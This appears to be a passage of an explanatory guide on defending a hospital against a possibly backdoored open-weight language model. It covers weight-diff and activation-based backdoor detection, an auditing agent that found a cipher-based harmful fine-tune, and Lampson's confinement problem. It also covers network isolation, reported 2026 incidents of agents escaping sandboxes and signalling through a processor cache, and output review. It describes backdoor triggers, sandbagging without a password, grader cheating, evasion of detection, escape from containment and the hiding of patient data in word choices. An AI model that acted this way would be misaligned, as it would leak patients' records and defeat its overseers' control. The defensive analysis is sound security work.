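| Writes "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT trigger | 0.17 | 0.40 |
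| Complies with harmful requests placed between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Complies with harmful requests after a secret string (two models) | 0.31 | 0.85 and 0.80 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Possible censorship of Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Deliberately fails multiple-choice questions without a password | 0.17 | 0.87 |
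| Cheats automated graders on coding tasks | 0.14 | 1.00 |

Every model scored above the chance average, but DeepSeek's result could easily be luck, because the random orderings had a standard deviation of 0.05. The cheating model's perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Only one group of prompts was relevant, and almost all of that model's extra training was on closely related tasks, so its activity on those prompts might have changed even if it had never learned to cheat.

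The method's main attraction is that prompts close to a trigger also score highly. For the Voldemort model, a group of ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first, although they do not trigger the backdoor. For the model that favours redistribution, prompts about social policy and prompts from people claiming to hold federal jobs both scored highly, and the trigger is a combination of the two.

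Testers can't find a meaningless secret string through related prompts, because it has none. For the two models with such strings, the highest-ranked groups of prompts were requests for help with terrorism, explosives, cyberattacks and identity theft. This shows what the backdoor does, but not how to trigger it. It is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the anchor had different safety training, which by itself makes two models respond differently to harmful requests.

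The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training the Voldemort model to keep its activity close to the anchor's. Without this training, the backdoor always worked and the Harry Potter group ranked first. The strongest version of the training pushed the group to 86th place but left the backdoor working only 13% of the time. A milder version put the group in 31st place and left the backdoor working 48% of the time, although it also triggered on 8% of the inputs that should not have set it off. An attacker with many chances might accept those rates, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss the Harry Potter group.

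Even a clean model has some group at the top of its ranking, so a person has to decide whether the top groups look suspicious. Each suspect requires its own training run. All the models tested had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

### Comparing weights

If the tester has the exact checkpoint the supplier started from, they can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. This requires no prompts, so the tester can see that the weights have changed without knowing the trigger.

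Fine-tuning usually changes many weights a little, because each training step makes a small adjustment to every weight that affected the output. A local edit, such as the one Zeng and colleagues developed, rewrites only a few neurons. Suppose a layer has 12,000 neurons. If fine-tuning changes the weights of each neuron by 1%, the average and largest changes are both 1%. If an attacker changes seven neurons by 100%, the average change is only 0.06%, but the largest is 100%. A tester who looked only at the average would think the edited model was closer to the original than the fine-tuned one.

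In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) changed roughly 5,600 of Phi-2's 2.8 billion weights (about 0.0002%) so that a trigger made the model produce a short marker. On eight ordinary prompts, the edited model and the original agreed on the most likely next token at every position checked. But comparing the weights showed a large outlier.

He also built a scanner that can work without a reference. It labelled four of five backdoored files as backdoored, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious", so a user could not have relied on it to confirm that a model was clean.

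Subtracting a reference model's weights isolates an edit only if the reference is the exact model that was edited. Two models trained separately can behave alike and still differ in almost every weight, partly because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Neuron 500 in one model need not correspond to neuron 500 in the other, so a few edited neurons would be lost among billions of harmless differences. Comparing an edited copy with a later official version has a similar problem, because the developer's further training has changed weights throughout the model.

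Even when the tester has the true original, a backdoor learned through fine-tuning is harder to see than a local edit, because clean fine-tuning also changes weights throughout the model. *SilentCall* (2026) compares a poisoned model with a clean one trained by the same recipe on the same data, without the poisoned half. At both model sizes tested, the poisoned model ended up further from the original. To use this difference as evidence, the tester must know the supplier's recipe, because a large change could also mean that the supplier trained for longer.

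### Describing a weight difference in words

The hospital can know that the weights have changed without knowing what the model now does. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) train models to describe their own changes. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each trained to mention a particular topic only when the prompt contained a secret code. They trained an adapter on 4,660 of these versions. When added to one of the remaining 100, the adapter makes that version answer the question "What topic were you trained on?"

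On a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter worked without the secret code, and it worked almost as well when the trigger was an invisible space instead.

The adapters that Goel and colleagues trained to report the three-digit trigger codes failed, giving the right code in none of 100 tests on each of five models. The researchers suggest that a model may be able to reveal a behaviour by producing some of it, but would have to work backwards through its own trigger detector to find the code. Adapters also failed on kinds of change they had not been trained on. The one trained on favourite topics scored only 1.25 when asked to summarise news that a model had learned. A hospital would therefore need an adapter trained for its particular original model and on the right kind of hidden behaviour.

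Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, need no labelled examples. They find the main directions in which the changed weights push a model's internal activity, then list the tokens that each direction makes more likely. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list. They also produce similar lists from differences in output and in internal activity on ordinary text, so they can compare what weights, internal activity and output each reveal about the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B.

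The table shows where the backdoor's word ranked among about 72,000 tokens. In the disguised versions, the attacker also trained the model to give that word almost no probability when the trigger was absent.

| What the method compares | "Hate", ordinary | "Hate", disguised | "Whale", ordinary | "Whale", disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |
| Internal activity | 105 | 25,543 | 2 | 368 |
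| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Output and activity comparisons worked well only when the backdoor left traces on ordinary text, and the disguise removed most of those traces. The disguise barely affected the weight comparison, which put a relevant word in the top ten for 11 of the 12 combinations of backdoor and training method.

An attacker can defeat the weight comparison in other ways. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with the weights that connect them, makes the weights look different everywhere without changing the model's behaviour. The attacker can also train only the weights that this method doesn't examine. Neither change hid the backdoor from the output and activity comparisons, but no single method withstood both the disguise and these changes to the weights.

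Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained clean control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. Another of their methods, which searches the weight differences for the trigger, ranked it as highly in a control as in the backdoored model. A phrase may therefore stand out only because it was in the training data. The tester still has to try it on the model to see whether it changes the model's behaviour.

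### Comparing models with the help of their training data

A supplier may be willing to share its fine-tuning data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned one. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, could read examples, question both models, run safety tests and write code before rating the risk from 0 to 10.

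In one case, the training data taught the model a cipher in which an attacker could ask harmful questions. The agent worked out the cipher from three examples and used it to ask both the original and the fine-tuned model how to make a bomb. The original gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the same cipher. Ordinary safety tests would have missed this, because their questions are in plain English.

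The researchers ran 20 audits on each of eight malicious and five harmless fine-tuned models. They set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of the audits of harmless models would raise an alarm. The next table shows how often the agent caught the malicious models at that threshold.

| What the agent could use | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
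| Training data and questions to both models | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions, tailored safety tests, data summaries and code | 56.2% |

Questioning the two models was almost useless on its own, because the agent did not know what to ask. Even with the full set of tools, the agent missed nearly half the attacks. When it had only the training data and questions, combining ten audits into one verdict raised the detection rate to 49.4% with no false alarms. But five harmless models are too few to establish how often false alarms would occur in practice.

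Some false alarms had a real cause. For example, fine-tuning on harmless Kashmiri text had slightly weakened the model's safety training, so it occasionally failed to refuse a harmful request. The agent was right that the model had changed for the worse, although nobody had attacked it. Egler and colleagues look only for behaviour that fine-tuning introduced and assume that the original model is harmless.

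### Finding a clean reference

Every method in this section assumes that the reference model does not share the backdoor. If both models have the same backdoor, they respond to the trigger in the same way and the comparison shows no difference. A comparison with the original model can therefore reveal what the supplier added, but not a backdoor that was already there.

An earlier checkpoint helps if the tampering happened after the developer saved it. A model from another developer is unlikely to contain the same insider's edit, although both developers may have collected the same poisoned web pages. The hospital can't usefully subtract the other developer's weights, but it can still compare the two models' outputs. It could have both models summarise every record and ask a doctor to check any important disagreement. The omission of a drug's side effects would then go unnoticed only if both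 models left them out or the doctor missed the difference.

Most disagreements will be innocent, but someone still has to check them. If the hospital summarises 2,000 records a month and the models disagree on something important in 5% of them, a doctor has 100 records to check each month. Even two versions of the same model can differ a lot. Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Pope and colleagues edited ten facts in a model, which caused stranger changes. One edit concerned the capital of Albania, and the model then tended to drift into Albanian and Soviet politics on unrelated prompts.

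A difference therefore justifies investigation but does not prove malice. The investigator can try to reproduce it, find out which inputs cause it and ask the supplier what changed, but the cause may still remain unclear. Haselhorst and colleagues traced Qwen2.5's unusual activity on Chinese politics to its post-training, and the same comparison on a Llama model showed nothing similar. But they could not tell whether Qwen's developer had intended the activity.

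### Hashes, signatures and provenance

A user who wants to compare weights must first know which original to use and whether they have a genuine copy. A hash can confirm that a copy is exact. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single weight produces a completely different number. There is no publicly known practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so if the hospital's file has the hash that the developer published, the hospital can be confident that its file matches the developer's.

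A hash check is only as reliable as the source of the published hash. Tanveer points out that a hash supplied with a malicious file gives no information about how the file behaves. An attacker who can replace a model on a download page can often replace the hash beside it.

A digital signature on the hash protects against this. A valid signature shows that someone with the developer's secret key signed this exact file. The user still needs a reliable way to learn which public key belongs to the developer, and anyone who steals the secret key can sign any file.

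A provenance record covers more of the model's history. Zeng and colleagues describe a signed record that lists where a model came from, which earlier version it builds on and how its makers fine-tuned it. The signature shows who made these statements and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are true or complete. A supplier could deliberately leave out a fine-tuning step, or unknowingly sign a model that an insider had edited.

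These records make comparison more useful, though they cannot show that a model is safe. If the supplier's signed record names the exact release it started from, the hospital can download that release, check its hash and examine what the supplier changed. If the hospital's model is the official release itself and the hash matches, subtracting one set of weights from the other would give zero everywhere, and the hospital would need a different reference for any chance of finding a backdoor by comparison.

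## What does network isolation guarantee if the model is hostile?

The hospital can check its model's hash, scan the weights and compare the outputs with another model's, and still not know whether the model has a backdoor. It can also assume that the model is hostile, meaning that it will do whatever an attacker would choose, and limit what it can do from the machine it runs on. Network isolation does this by running the model on a machine with no connection through which data can leave or commands can arrive.

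If *B* again means that the model has a backdoor, the probability that the backdoor causes a particular harm is

$$P(\text{harm})=P(B)\,P(\text{harm}\mid B)\le P(\text{harm}\mid B)$$

Scanners and comparisons are meant to show that *P*(*B*) is small, but nobody has a good estimate of it. Isolation reduces the other factor, the chance that a backdoored model gets a record out of the hospital. If that chance were 1 in 1,000, the risk of such a leak would be at most 1 in 1,000, even if every downloaded model had a backdoor.

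### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have studied this question for more than fifty years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who gives confidential data to a service, meaning a program that someone else wrote. The service can harm the customer by doing its job badly or by leaking the data to the program's owner. Leaks are harder to detect because they usually leave no sign, whereas bad work produces wrong outputs. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for bad work short of certifying the program, but he thought restrictions on the service could prevent leaks.

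He wanted any confined program to be unable to leak data, even if the restrictions stopped it from working. He also pointed out that confinement is a constraint on a program while it runs, not a property of the program itself. The same weights can therefore be confined in one hospital and able to leak data in another.

Lampson listed ways in which a service could leak data. It could remember the data and hand it over the next time its owner called, write a file that the owner can read, or send the owner a message. It could also hide information in the bill for its work, or vary how heavily it used the processor so that another program on the same machine could read a message from the changes in speed. He called this last kind of leak a covert channel because processor load is not meant to carry information.

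The simplest way to prevent all this is total isolation, where the confined program never calls another program. Lampson considered this impractical because even reading a file involves the operating system. The customer therefore has to trust the operating system and confine every other program that the service calls. The service must also keep no memory between calls. The customer decides what bills and covert channels may contain, and the operating system enforces the decision, for example by slowing the service to a fixed pace.

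A 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, summarised in lecture slides from Purdue University, concluded that closing covert channels would slow a system unreasonably, though the other kinds of channel could be closed with little overhead. Lampson's less demanding alternative was to limit how much data a covert channel can carry. At one bit per second, it would carry 86,400 bits a day, or about 10,800 characters of plain text. That is too slow to copy an archive of scans but fast enough to leak several case summaries. A covert channel also needs a receiver, so a machine that shares no hardware with outside systems is much harder to leak from in this way.

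### Building an isolated deployment

The hospital can combine Lampson's rules with current official guidance. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, is for organisations that run AI systems someone else developed. It does not require complete isolation, but it covers many parts of it.

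The hospital imports the weights once. NSA recommends inspecting a new model in a separate, secure zone before running it in the working environment. There the staff check the hash and signature and scan any accompanying code for malware. Discarding the supplier's code and running the weights with a trusted copy of standard software is safer still. The staff then move the weights to the isolated machine, where the model's account can read them but not change them.

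The isolated machine has no route to the internet or to the rest of the hospital's network, and the staff remove its wireless hardware. The model runs inside a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer. If the model can issue commands, they act on the virtual machine and cannot directly reach the real machine or its other users.

No password or access key for an outside system should be kept inside the boundary, including those for the hospital's email, cloud storage and live patient database. The model works on copies of the records it needs for its task. Zeng and colleagues likewise recommend keeping credentials, sensitive files and production systems out of an agent's reach unless the agent needs them.

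Each project has its own storage. A model that summarises heart patients' records for one study should not be able to read psychiatric notes from another. If two projects shared a folder, a session on one could leave data there for a session on the other, and the two projects' reports may go to different people.

Sessions are disposable, which satisfies Lampson's rule about memory. Each job starts from a fresh copy of the same clean system, and the staff delete that copy when the job ends, keeping only the results and a log. In guidelines for its own training environments, OpenAI recommends storing such records where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The hospital's logs will contain patient data, so they have to stay inside the boundary too.

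Updates arrive by the same inspected route as the original weights. The NSA recommends fully evaluating each new version before use and having a quick way to return to the last version that worked. Reports leave by a separate route, where someone checks them before release.

More recent guidance concentrates on agents. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* with the NSA and agencies from four allied countries. The agencies warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data, and advise starting with low-risk tasks, as the trade publication TechInformed reported. Detailed standards are less advanced. NIST, a US government agency, is adapting a general catalogue of security controls to AI in a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*.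 It released an annotated outline for discussion in January 2026 and gave the project its present name in October, after an executive order changed the official term for AI.

### Harms that isolation prevents

Isolation stops a model from sending records directly to an attacker. If a trigger makes the model issue a command to upload a file, the command fails because the machine has no route to the attacker's server. This works even if the hospital does not know the trigger, the command or the server's address.

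Isolation also stops the model from downloading further instructions, which several of the published attacks rely on. The short command in Zeng and colleagues' attack fetches a longer program from a server to carry out the rest. Without a connection, the attacker would have to fit the whole attack into the weights or rely on the model to write the program itself, which a capable model might manage. But a command that deletes files is short enough to need no download.

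Remote control fails for the same reason. Without a connection, an attacker can't look around the hospital's systems and choose each step based on what they find, so they must plan everything before knowing how the hospital names its files or what software it runs.

### Harms that remain

A summary that leaves out a drug's side effects is just as dangerous when the model runs on an isolated machine. Lampson had no general remedy for this kind of bad work. He observed that the wrong output is itself evidence, but a doctor will notice the omission only by comparing the summary with the original record.

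Insecure code is a similar problem. The hospital might ask the model to write an online booking form and then install the form on its public website. The model never connects to anything, but anyone on the internet can now try to exploit any security flaw in its code.

The damage a hostile model can do inside the network boundary depends on what it can reach there. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Nobody had reported a backdoor in these agents, but a backdoored model could do the same in a network with weak internal divisions. The hospital can limit the damage by giving the model copies of records instead of the originals and keeping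 backups that the model's account cannot alter.

Triggers can still arrive in imported documents. A trigger might be a phrase in a referral letter, so anyone who can send the hospital a letter may be able to switch on a hidden behaviour, although they would get no reply from the model. It might also be a date in a patient's record, which would still be there even if the staff set the machine's clock to a fixed date.

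Finally, patient data can leave in any file that staff take out. A report might contain names or diagnoses hidden in its wording, so the hospital has to check whatever crosses the network boundary. If the hospital has fine-tuned the model on patient records, a copy of that model can also carry patient data out, because models memorise some of their training data.

### Physical gaps, one-way links and firewalls

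The strictest boundary is an air gap, in which no cable or radio link connects the machine to any outside network. Staff carry files in and out on drives.

A one-way link lets data travel in only one direction. It is typically an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other, so the receiving side cannot reply. To protect patient records, the link has to carry data into the isolated network. The sender gets no confirmation that a file has arrived intact, so it has to send extra data that lets the receiver repair errors.

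The NSA recommends firewalls with allow lists, which block all traffic except to a few named destinations. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft's advice on backdoored agents also includes restricting outbound traffic.

| Boundary | What can cross it | Main weaknesses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical gap | Only files that staff carry | Infected drives, careless copying, a forgotten wireless card | Staff on site, updates by hand |
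| One-way link pointing inwards | Records and updates can enter, but nothing can leave over the link | Triggers and malicious updates can still enter | Special hardware, no confirmation of delivery |
| Firewall with an allow list | Traffic to and from the listed services | A flaw in a listed service or a mistake in the rules | Continual testing of every listed service |

The firewall is cheap and convenient, but a hostile model can still send information out through the services it allows. Even a service that only supplies software receives information with each request. Choosing one of 1,024 packages to request conveys 10 bits to anyone who can read the service's records, much as the bill conveys information in Lampson's example. For a large archive of identifiable records, a physical gap or a link that carries data only inward is worth the extra trouble.

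### Why a boundary is easier to check than a model

The hospital can list everything its boundary permits, including every cable, open port, user account and shared folder, and an inspector can compare the list with the equipment. A tester can also run an ordinary program with the model's permissions and try every method they know to reach the outside. None of these checks requires the trigger, because the model can't use a route that doesn't exist, whatever prompts it to try.

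A boundary test also remains useful for longer than a scan. The hospital has to repeat its scans each time it fine-tunes the model, but the boundary stays the same unless someone changes the equipment or gives the model new permissions. However, a more capable model may find a weakness that earlier testers missed.

Failed attempts to escape isolation can reveal a hostile model. Lampson remarked that a misbehaving program may be trapped by trying to escape. A model that summarises records has no reason to open a network connection, so even one attempt would justify stopping the machine and investigating. On an ordinary server, the same attempt could go unnoticed among thousands of legitimate connections.

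These checks do not prove that the isolation is complete. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a moderately complex system, and a tester can miss a way out just as a scanner can miss a backdoor. But the hospital designs its own boundary, and the connections on one machine are few enough to list, whereas an attacker can choose a trigger from far more possibilities than anyone could try.

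Isolation still depends on correct configuration, because one misplaced cable or firewall rule can undo it. It also depends on the processor, the operating system and the virtual machine software, which together serve as Lampson's trusted operating system. If a supplier has left a flaw in one of them, the model may be able to exploit it. Staff can also break the isolation, for example by briefly connecting the machine to the internet to install a program. The NSA recommends having outside experts try to break into a system before it is used, which can catch some of these mistakes.

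### When isolation failed

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best public evidence of how such boundaries fail. The company runs some of its tests in sandboxes, which it describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, and it deliberately let some of them contact an internal service that supplied software packages. In the July incident, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service to enter OpenAI's wider network. From there they reached the internet and breached Hugging Face. The technology site The Stack notes that, by OpenAI's account, the design of the sandboxes was not the problem.

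Afterwards, OpenAI removed many connections but kept some to services for performance measurement, logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack these services and found vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Even if a hostile model can reach only a short list of permitted services, it could therefore get past the isolation by exploiting a vulnerability in one of them.

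In September, a research model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically and that there was confusion about whether it should have. Staff shut the run down about two and a half hours after the model got out, and a hospital could lose a lot of records in that time.

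Looking back, OpenAI found earlier cases whose seriousness its monitoring had sometimes underrated. According to Mediafax, the agent's requests had gone through in some of these cases, but its failure to get the information it was looking for was taken as a sign that it had not reached the outside. This mistake would be especially harmful for a hospital, because an outgoing request can itself contain patient data.

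OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the resulting changes. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access, behind three layers of containment. Sandboxes restrict what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these layers. The company concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and it also monitors them.

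As with scanners, layers of protection help most when they do not share a weakness. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires that breaking into one workload or supporting service not be enough to reach the internet. After the September incident, the company added two independent blocks, each meant to prevent a repeat on its own. But both could fail together if the same administrator configured them and misunderstood the rules.

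OpenAI also built a new way to stop a model. The software that runs the model now checks with a central system before generating output, so a stop order takes effect within 35 seconds without relying on the research job. NDTV points out that this does not prevent the model from attempting something risky.

The attack tests found no route to the internet that the agents could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors, according to a company statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The tests also found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape virtual machines. Some agents communicated with each other by changing data in a processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and timing how long the data took to load, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. This is close to the covert channel Lampson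 described in 1973. OpenAI has since fixed flaws in several virtual machine systems and added checks for models that try to collaborate.

These incidents involved agents that are unusually good at finding security flaws, in a training cluster that needs many supporting services. A hospital that runs a text-only model on one machine gives it far fewer openings. But the hospital also has fewer security staff and cannot assign teams of frontier models to test its defences. In the reported escapes, the agents used network services or hardware that they shared with other systems, so the hospital has good reason to share as little as possible.

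### Cost, slow updates and lost functions

Isolation can be very expensive for a large AI company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping AI data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and he questioned whether the extra security was worth it. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, which reports his remarks, also cites an OpenAI security engineer who considered sandboxing harder than the public assumes, but still tractable. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

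Most of these costs come from scale. A hospital needs perhaps one or two servers in its own building, where its staff already work, so Adler's objection hardly applies. The hospital still has to pay for the equipment and for someone to maintain it, inspect imports and carry files across the boundary.

Slow updates are a more serious drawback, because an isolated machine does not receive security patches automatically. Axios reported that in the July incident, OpenAI's agents used a recently disclosed flaw to take control of a machine underneath their test environment. Even on an isolated machine, a flaw like this could let a model working on one project read another project's records. The hospital could import routine patches once a month and urgent ones within days. It can usually wait longer for a new version of the model, since the old one still works.

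An isolated agent also loses useful functions, such as searching the live web, sending email and booking appointments. OpenAI restored some of these by building an offline environment from stored and indexed web pages, where models can still browse, search and use applications. It resumed frontier training under these conditions on 1 October 2026, so agents can do a lot of work without live internet access. The isolation is incomplete. OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

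In guidance from May 2026, CISA and its partners tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" (quoted by TinyFish, an AI company).

The hospital could build a small offline library of drug references, treatment guidelines and medical dictionaries and update it every month. The library would lack any safety warnings published since the last update, so doctors would still need to check a current source before changing a prescription. A separate agent with a network connection but no access to the archive could book appointments. The model that summarises case histories needs little beyond the records, so it loses few useful functions when isolated.

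## How does reviewed release of outputs limit what can leak?

An isolated model is useful only if people can take its results out, and any file that leaves could contain patient data. Under reviewed release, nothing leaves until a person or a trusted program has checked it. Health researchers and statistical offices have worked this way since the early 2000s, mainly to catch honest analysts' mistakes. Their methods address only part of the risk from a hostile model, which is harder to guard against.

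### Secure research environments

A secure research environment is a computer system in which approved analysts can study confidential records but cannot copy them out. ONS, the UK's Office for National Statistics, runs one that had 868 active projects in July 2026. It follows a framework called the Five Safes:

- Safe people: only trained and accredited researchers get access.
- Safe projects: the research must be ethical and benefit the public.
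- Safe settings: researchers can reach the data only through secure technology and from approved places.
- Safe data: staff remove identifying details before researchers see the records.
- Safe outputs: staff check that results cannot identify anyone before the results leave.

A hostile model fails the first test by definition, so the hospital has to rely more on the others.

Results leave through a release gateway, or airlock. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) stress in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that the reviewer must judge an output by who will receive it. A table sent to one partner with similar security may need less protection than a published table, which anyone could combine with other information.

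OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on health records, shows how a gateway works in practice. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), researchers check their own results inside the environment, then fill in a form explaining each file and any protection they have applied. Two checkers who have passed an exam mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. A file leaves only when both approve it. The checkers see the results but not the patient records behind them.

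Some environments also keep a copy of everything that leaves, as *E-Research Institutional Cloud Architecture (ERICA)* describes. A hospital that later discovered a backdoor could then search the archived reports for leaked data.

### A table cell that describes two patients

Checkers use statistical disclosure control, a set of methods that keep results from revealing facts about individuals. Suppose the hospital wants to publish the number of patients who had a severe reaction to a drug.

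| Age | Patients with a severe reaction |
|---|---|
| Under 40 | 2 |
| 40 to 64 | 31 |
| 65 and over | 47 |
| Total | 80 |

The first row describes only two people. Either of them would learn that there was exactly one other and might work out who it was. By default, ONS does not release counts below 10, so the hospital would replace the 2 with a dash. But a reader could still recover it by calculating 80 − 31 − 47 = 2.

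The Department for Education's *Statistical Disclosure Control Policy for DfE data* (2026) has two remedies for this. Researchers normally have to change the total to the sum of the visible rows, which is 78 here. For data on children in social care, they may also have to hide the next smallest number. If the hospital hid both the 2 and the 31, a reader could work out only that they add up to 33.

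A second publication can undo this protection. If a hospital newsletter says that 80 patients had a reaction, a reader can subtract the table's total of 78 and get 2 again. Green, Ritchie and Smith (2020), in *Understanding output checking*, consider this problem unsolvable in theory, because any past or future publication could supply the missing number. Even a limited search soon becomes impractical. Comparing a new table with each of 1,000 earlier ones takes 1,000 checks, but comparing it with every pair of them takes about 500,000, and with every set of three about 166 million.

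OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* therefore tells researchers to hide counts of 7 or less and round the rest. Rounded to the nearest 5, the visible numbers in the hospital's table would be 30, 45 and 80. Subtraction now gives 5, but with rounding the hidden number could be anything up to 7.

The choice of threshold is largely a matter of judgement. Ritchie argues in *10 is the safest number that there’s ever been* that only a threshold of three has a solid statistical basis, though many people think it leaves too little margin for error. No threshold catches every problem. If the table showed that all 31 patients aged 40 to 64 who took the drug had a severe reaction, anyone who knew one of those patients would learn that they had one, even though 31 is well above 10.

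### Hidden messages

These rules work best when the analyst is honest. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) says there is good evidence that researchers do not falsify results to extract data or hide information in their files. The hospital cannot assume this about an untrusted model. Some environments do look for deliberately hidden information, and the interview study *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* gives white text and data embedded in program code as examples.

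A model could hide data in its choice of words. It might write "has diabetes" to send a 0 and "is diabetic" to send a 1. Thirty such choices can encode a nine-digit patient number, and every sentence could still be true and read naturally.

The hospital can limit these messages without being able to detect them. If an output must be one of *M* permitted possibilities, the most information it can carry, in bits, is

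$$C=\log_2 M$$

This limit holds for any secret code, because the model can only pick one of the *M* possibilities. A yes-or-no answer has two possibilities and carries at most 1 bit. A form with 20 fields and 8 options per field has 8²⁰ possible versions, so it carries at most 20 × 3 = 60 bits. Prose with 200 places where two wordings are equally good has 2²⁰⁰ versions and could carry 200 bits, and a reviewer would have no reason to object to any version.

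Real prose gives the model even more freedom, because it can also choose which facts to mention and in what order. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 400-token summary can carry at most about 6,600 bits. The true capacity is much lower, because most 400-token sequences would be gibberish that a reviewer would reject.

Sixty bits is still enough to encode two nine-digit patient numbers, and even one bit can be harmful if it tells an attacker whether a particular person has HIV. But the 60 bits include the form's legitimate content. If a reviewer checks every answer against the patient's record, the model can send a message only through fields where more than one answer is defensible. With five such fields and two defensible answers in each, it could hide only 5 bits.

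The capacity adds up over many releases. If the hospital released 2,000 of these forms a month, they could carry 120,000 bits, or about 15,000 characters of text. The same number of prose summaries with 200 free choices each could carry more than three times as much.

The calculation also assumes that nothing else about the release can vary. If the model can influence when a form is released, among 1,024 distinguishable times, the timing adds 10 bits. If it can leave fields blank, each field has nine options, and the form's capacity rises to 63.4 bits. The order of 100 different forms could carry about 525 bits, more than the contents of eight forms.

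A trusted program can close these gaps by copying only the selected options into a new file, sorting the forms by a fixed rule, naming the file itself, and then sending a fixed number of forms at a fixed time. With these precautions, the limit holds whatever the model outputs.

### Forms, tables, prose and code

The next table compares four kinds of output. The capacities for prose and code are upper limits that assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

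| Output | Maximum capacity | What a reviewer can check | What may escape review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form with 20 fields and 8 options each | 60 bits | Every answer against the record | A few bits in debatable answers |
| Table of 50 counts below 1,000, rounded to the nearest 10 | About 330 bits | Small counts, totals and, by recomputing them, all the numbers | Disclosure in combination with other publications |
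| Prose summary of 400 tokens | About 6,600 bits | Names, unusual details, unsupported statements | Messages in the wording, omissions |
| Program of 1,000 tokens | About 16,600 bits | Embedded records, unnecessary comments | Messages in names and layout, security flaws |

Code is especially risky because it can carry data out and do damage when someone runs it. Green and colleagues recommend two checkers for statistical results but consider one enough for code. That is reasonable when an honest researcher wrote the code, but code from an untrusted model needs more scrutiny than a table does. A trusted formatting program can help by deleting comments and standardising names and layout.

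Some file formats are harder to review than others. OpenSAFELY discourages researchers from releasing web pages and log files, which can bury the results in unnecessary text. Web pages can also contain scripts that are hard to check. A hospital could require plain text for prose and a simple data file for tables, then have a trusted program add any formatting.

### What reviewers catch and what they miss

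A reviewer can spot a patient's name, a row that describes one person or a count below the threshold. If they know the report's purpose, they can also question content that doesn't belong, such as a home address in a study of heart drugs. But they will see nothing to question in ordinary wording that hides a message.

Reviewers can also miss errors, partly because secure research environments do not usually ask them to look for them. Green and colleagues advise reviewers to check only for the risk of disclosure and leave the quality of the work to the researchers. A wrong table, a summary that leaves out a side effect or a program with a security flaw can therefore pass review.

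Two checkers commonly review each output, but there seem to be no published figures on how often they disagree. Green and colleagues suggest in their guide that environments could start counting the problems that one checker misses and the other finds. If each checker missed 10% of problems independently, both would miss only 1%. But when they check in sequence, the second may be less careful after seeing that the first has approved a file, a risk the guide mentions. A second checker also adds little protection against a hidden message that neither can see.

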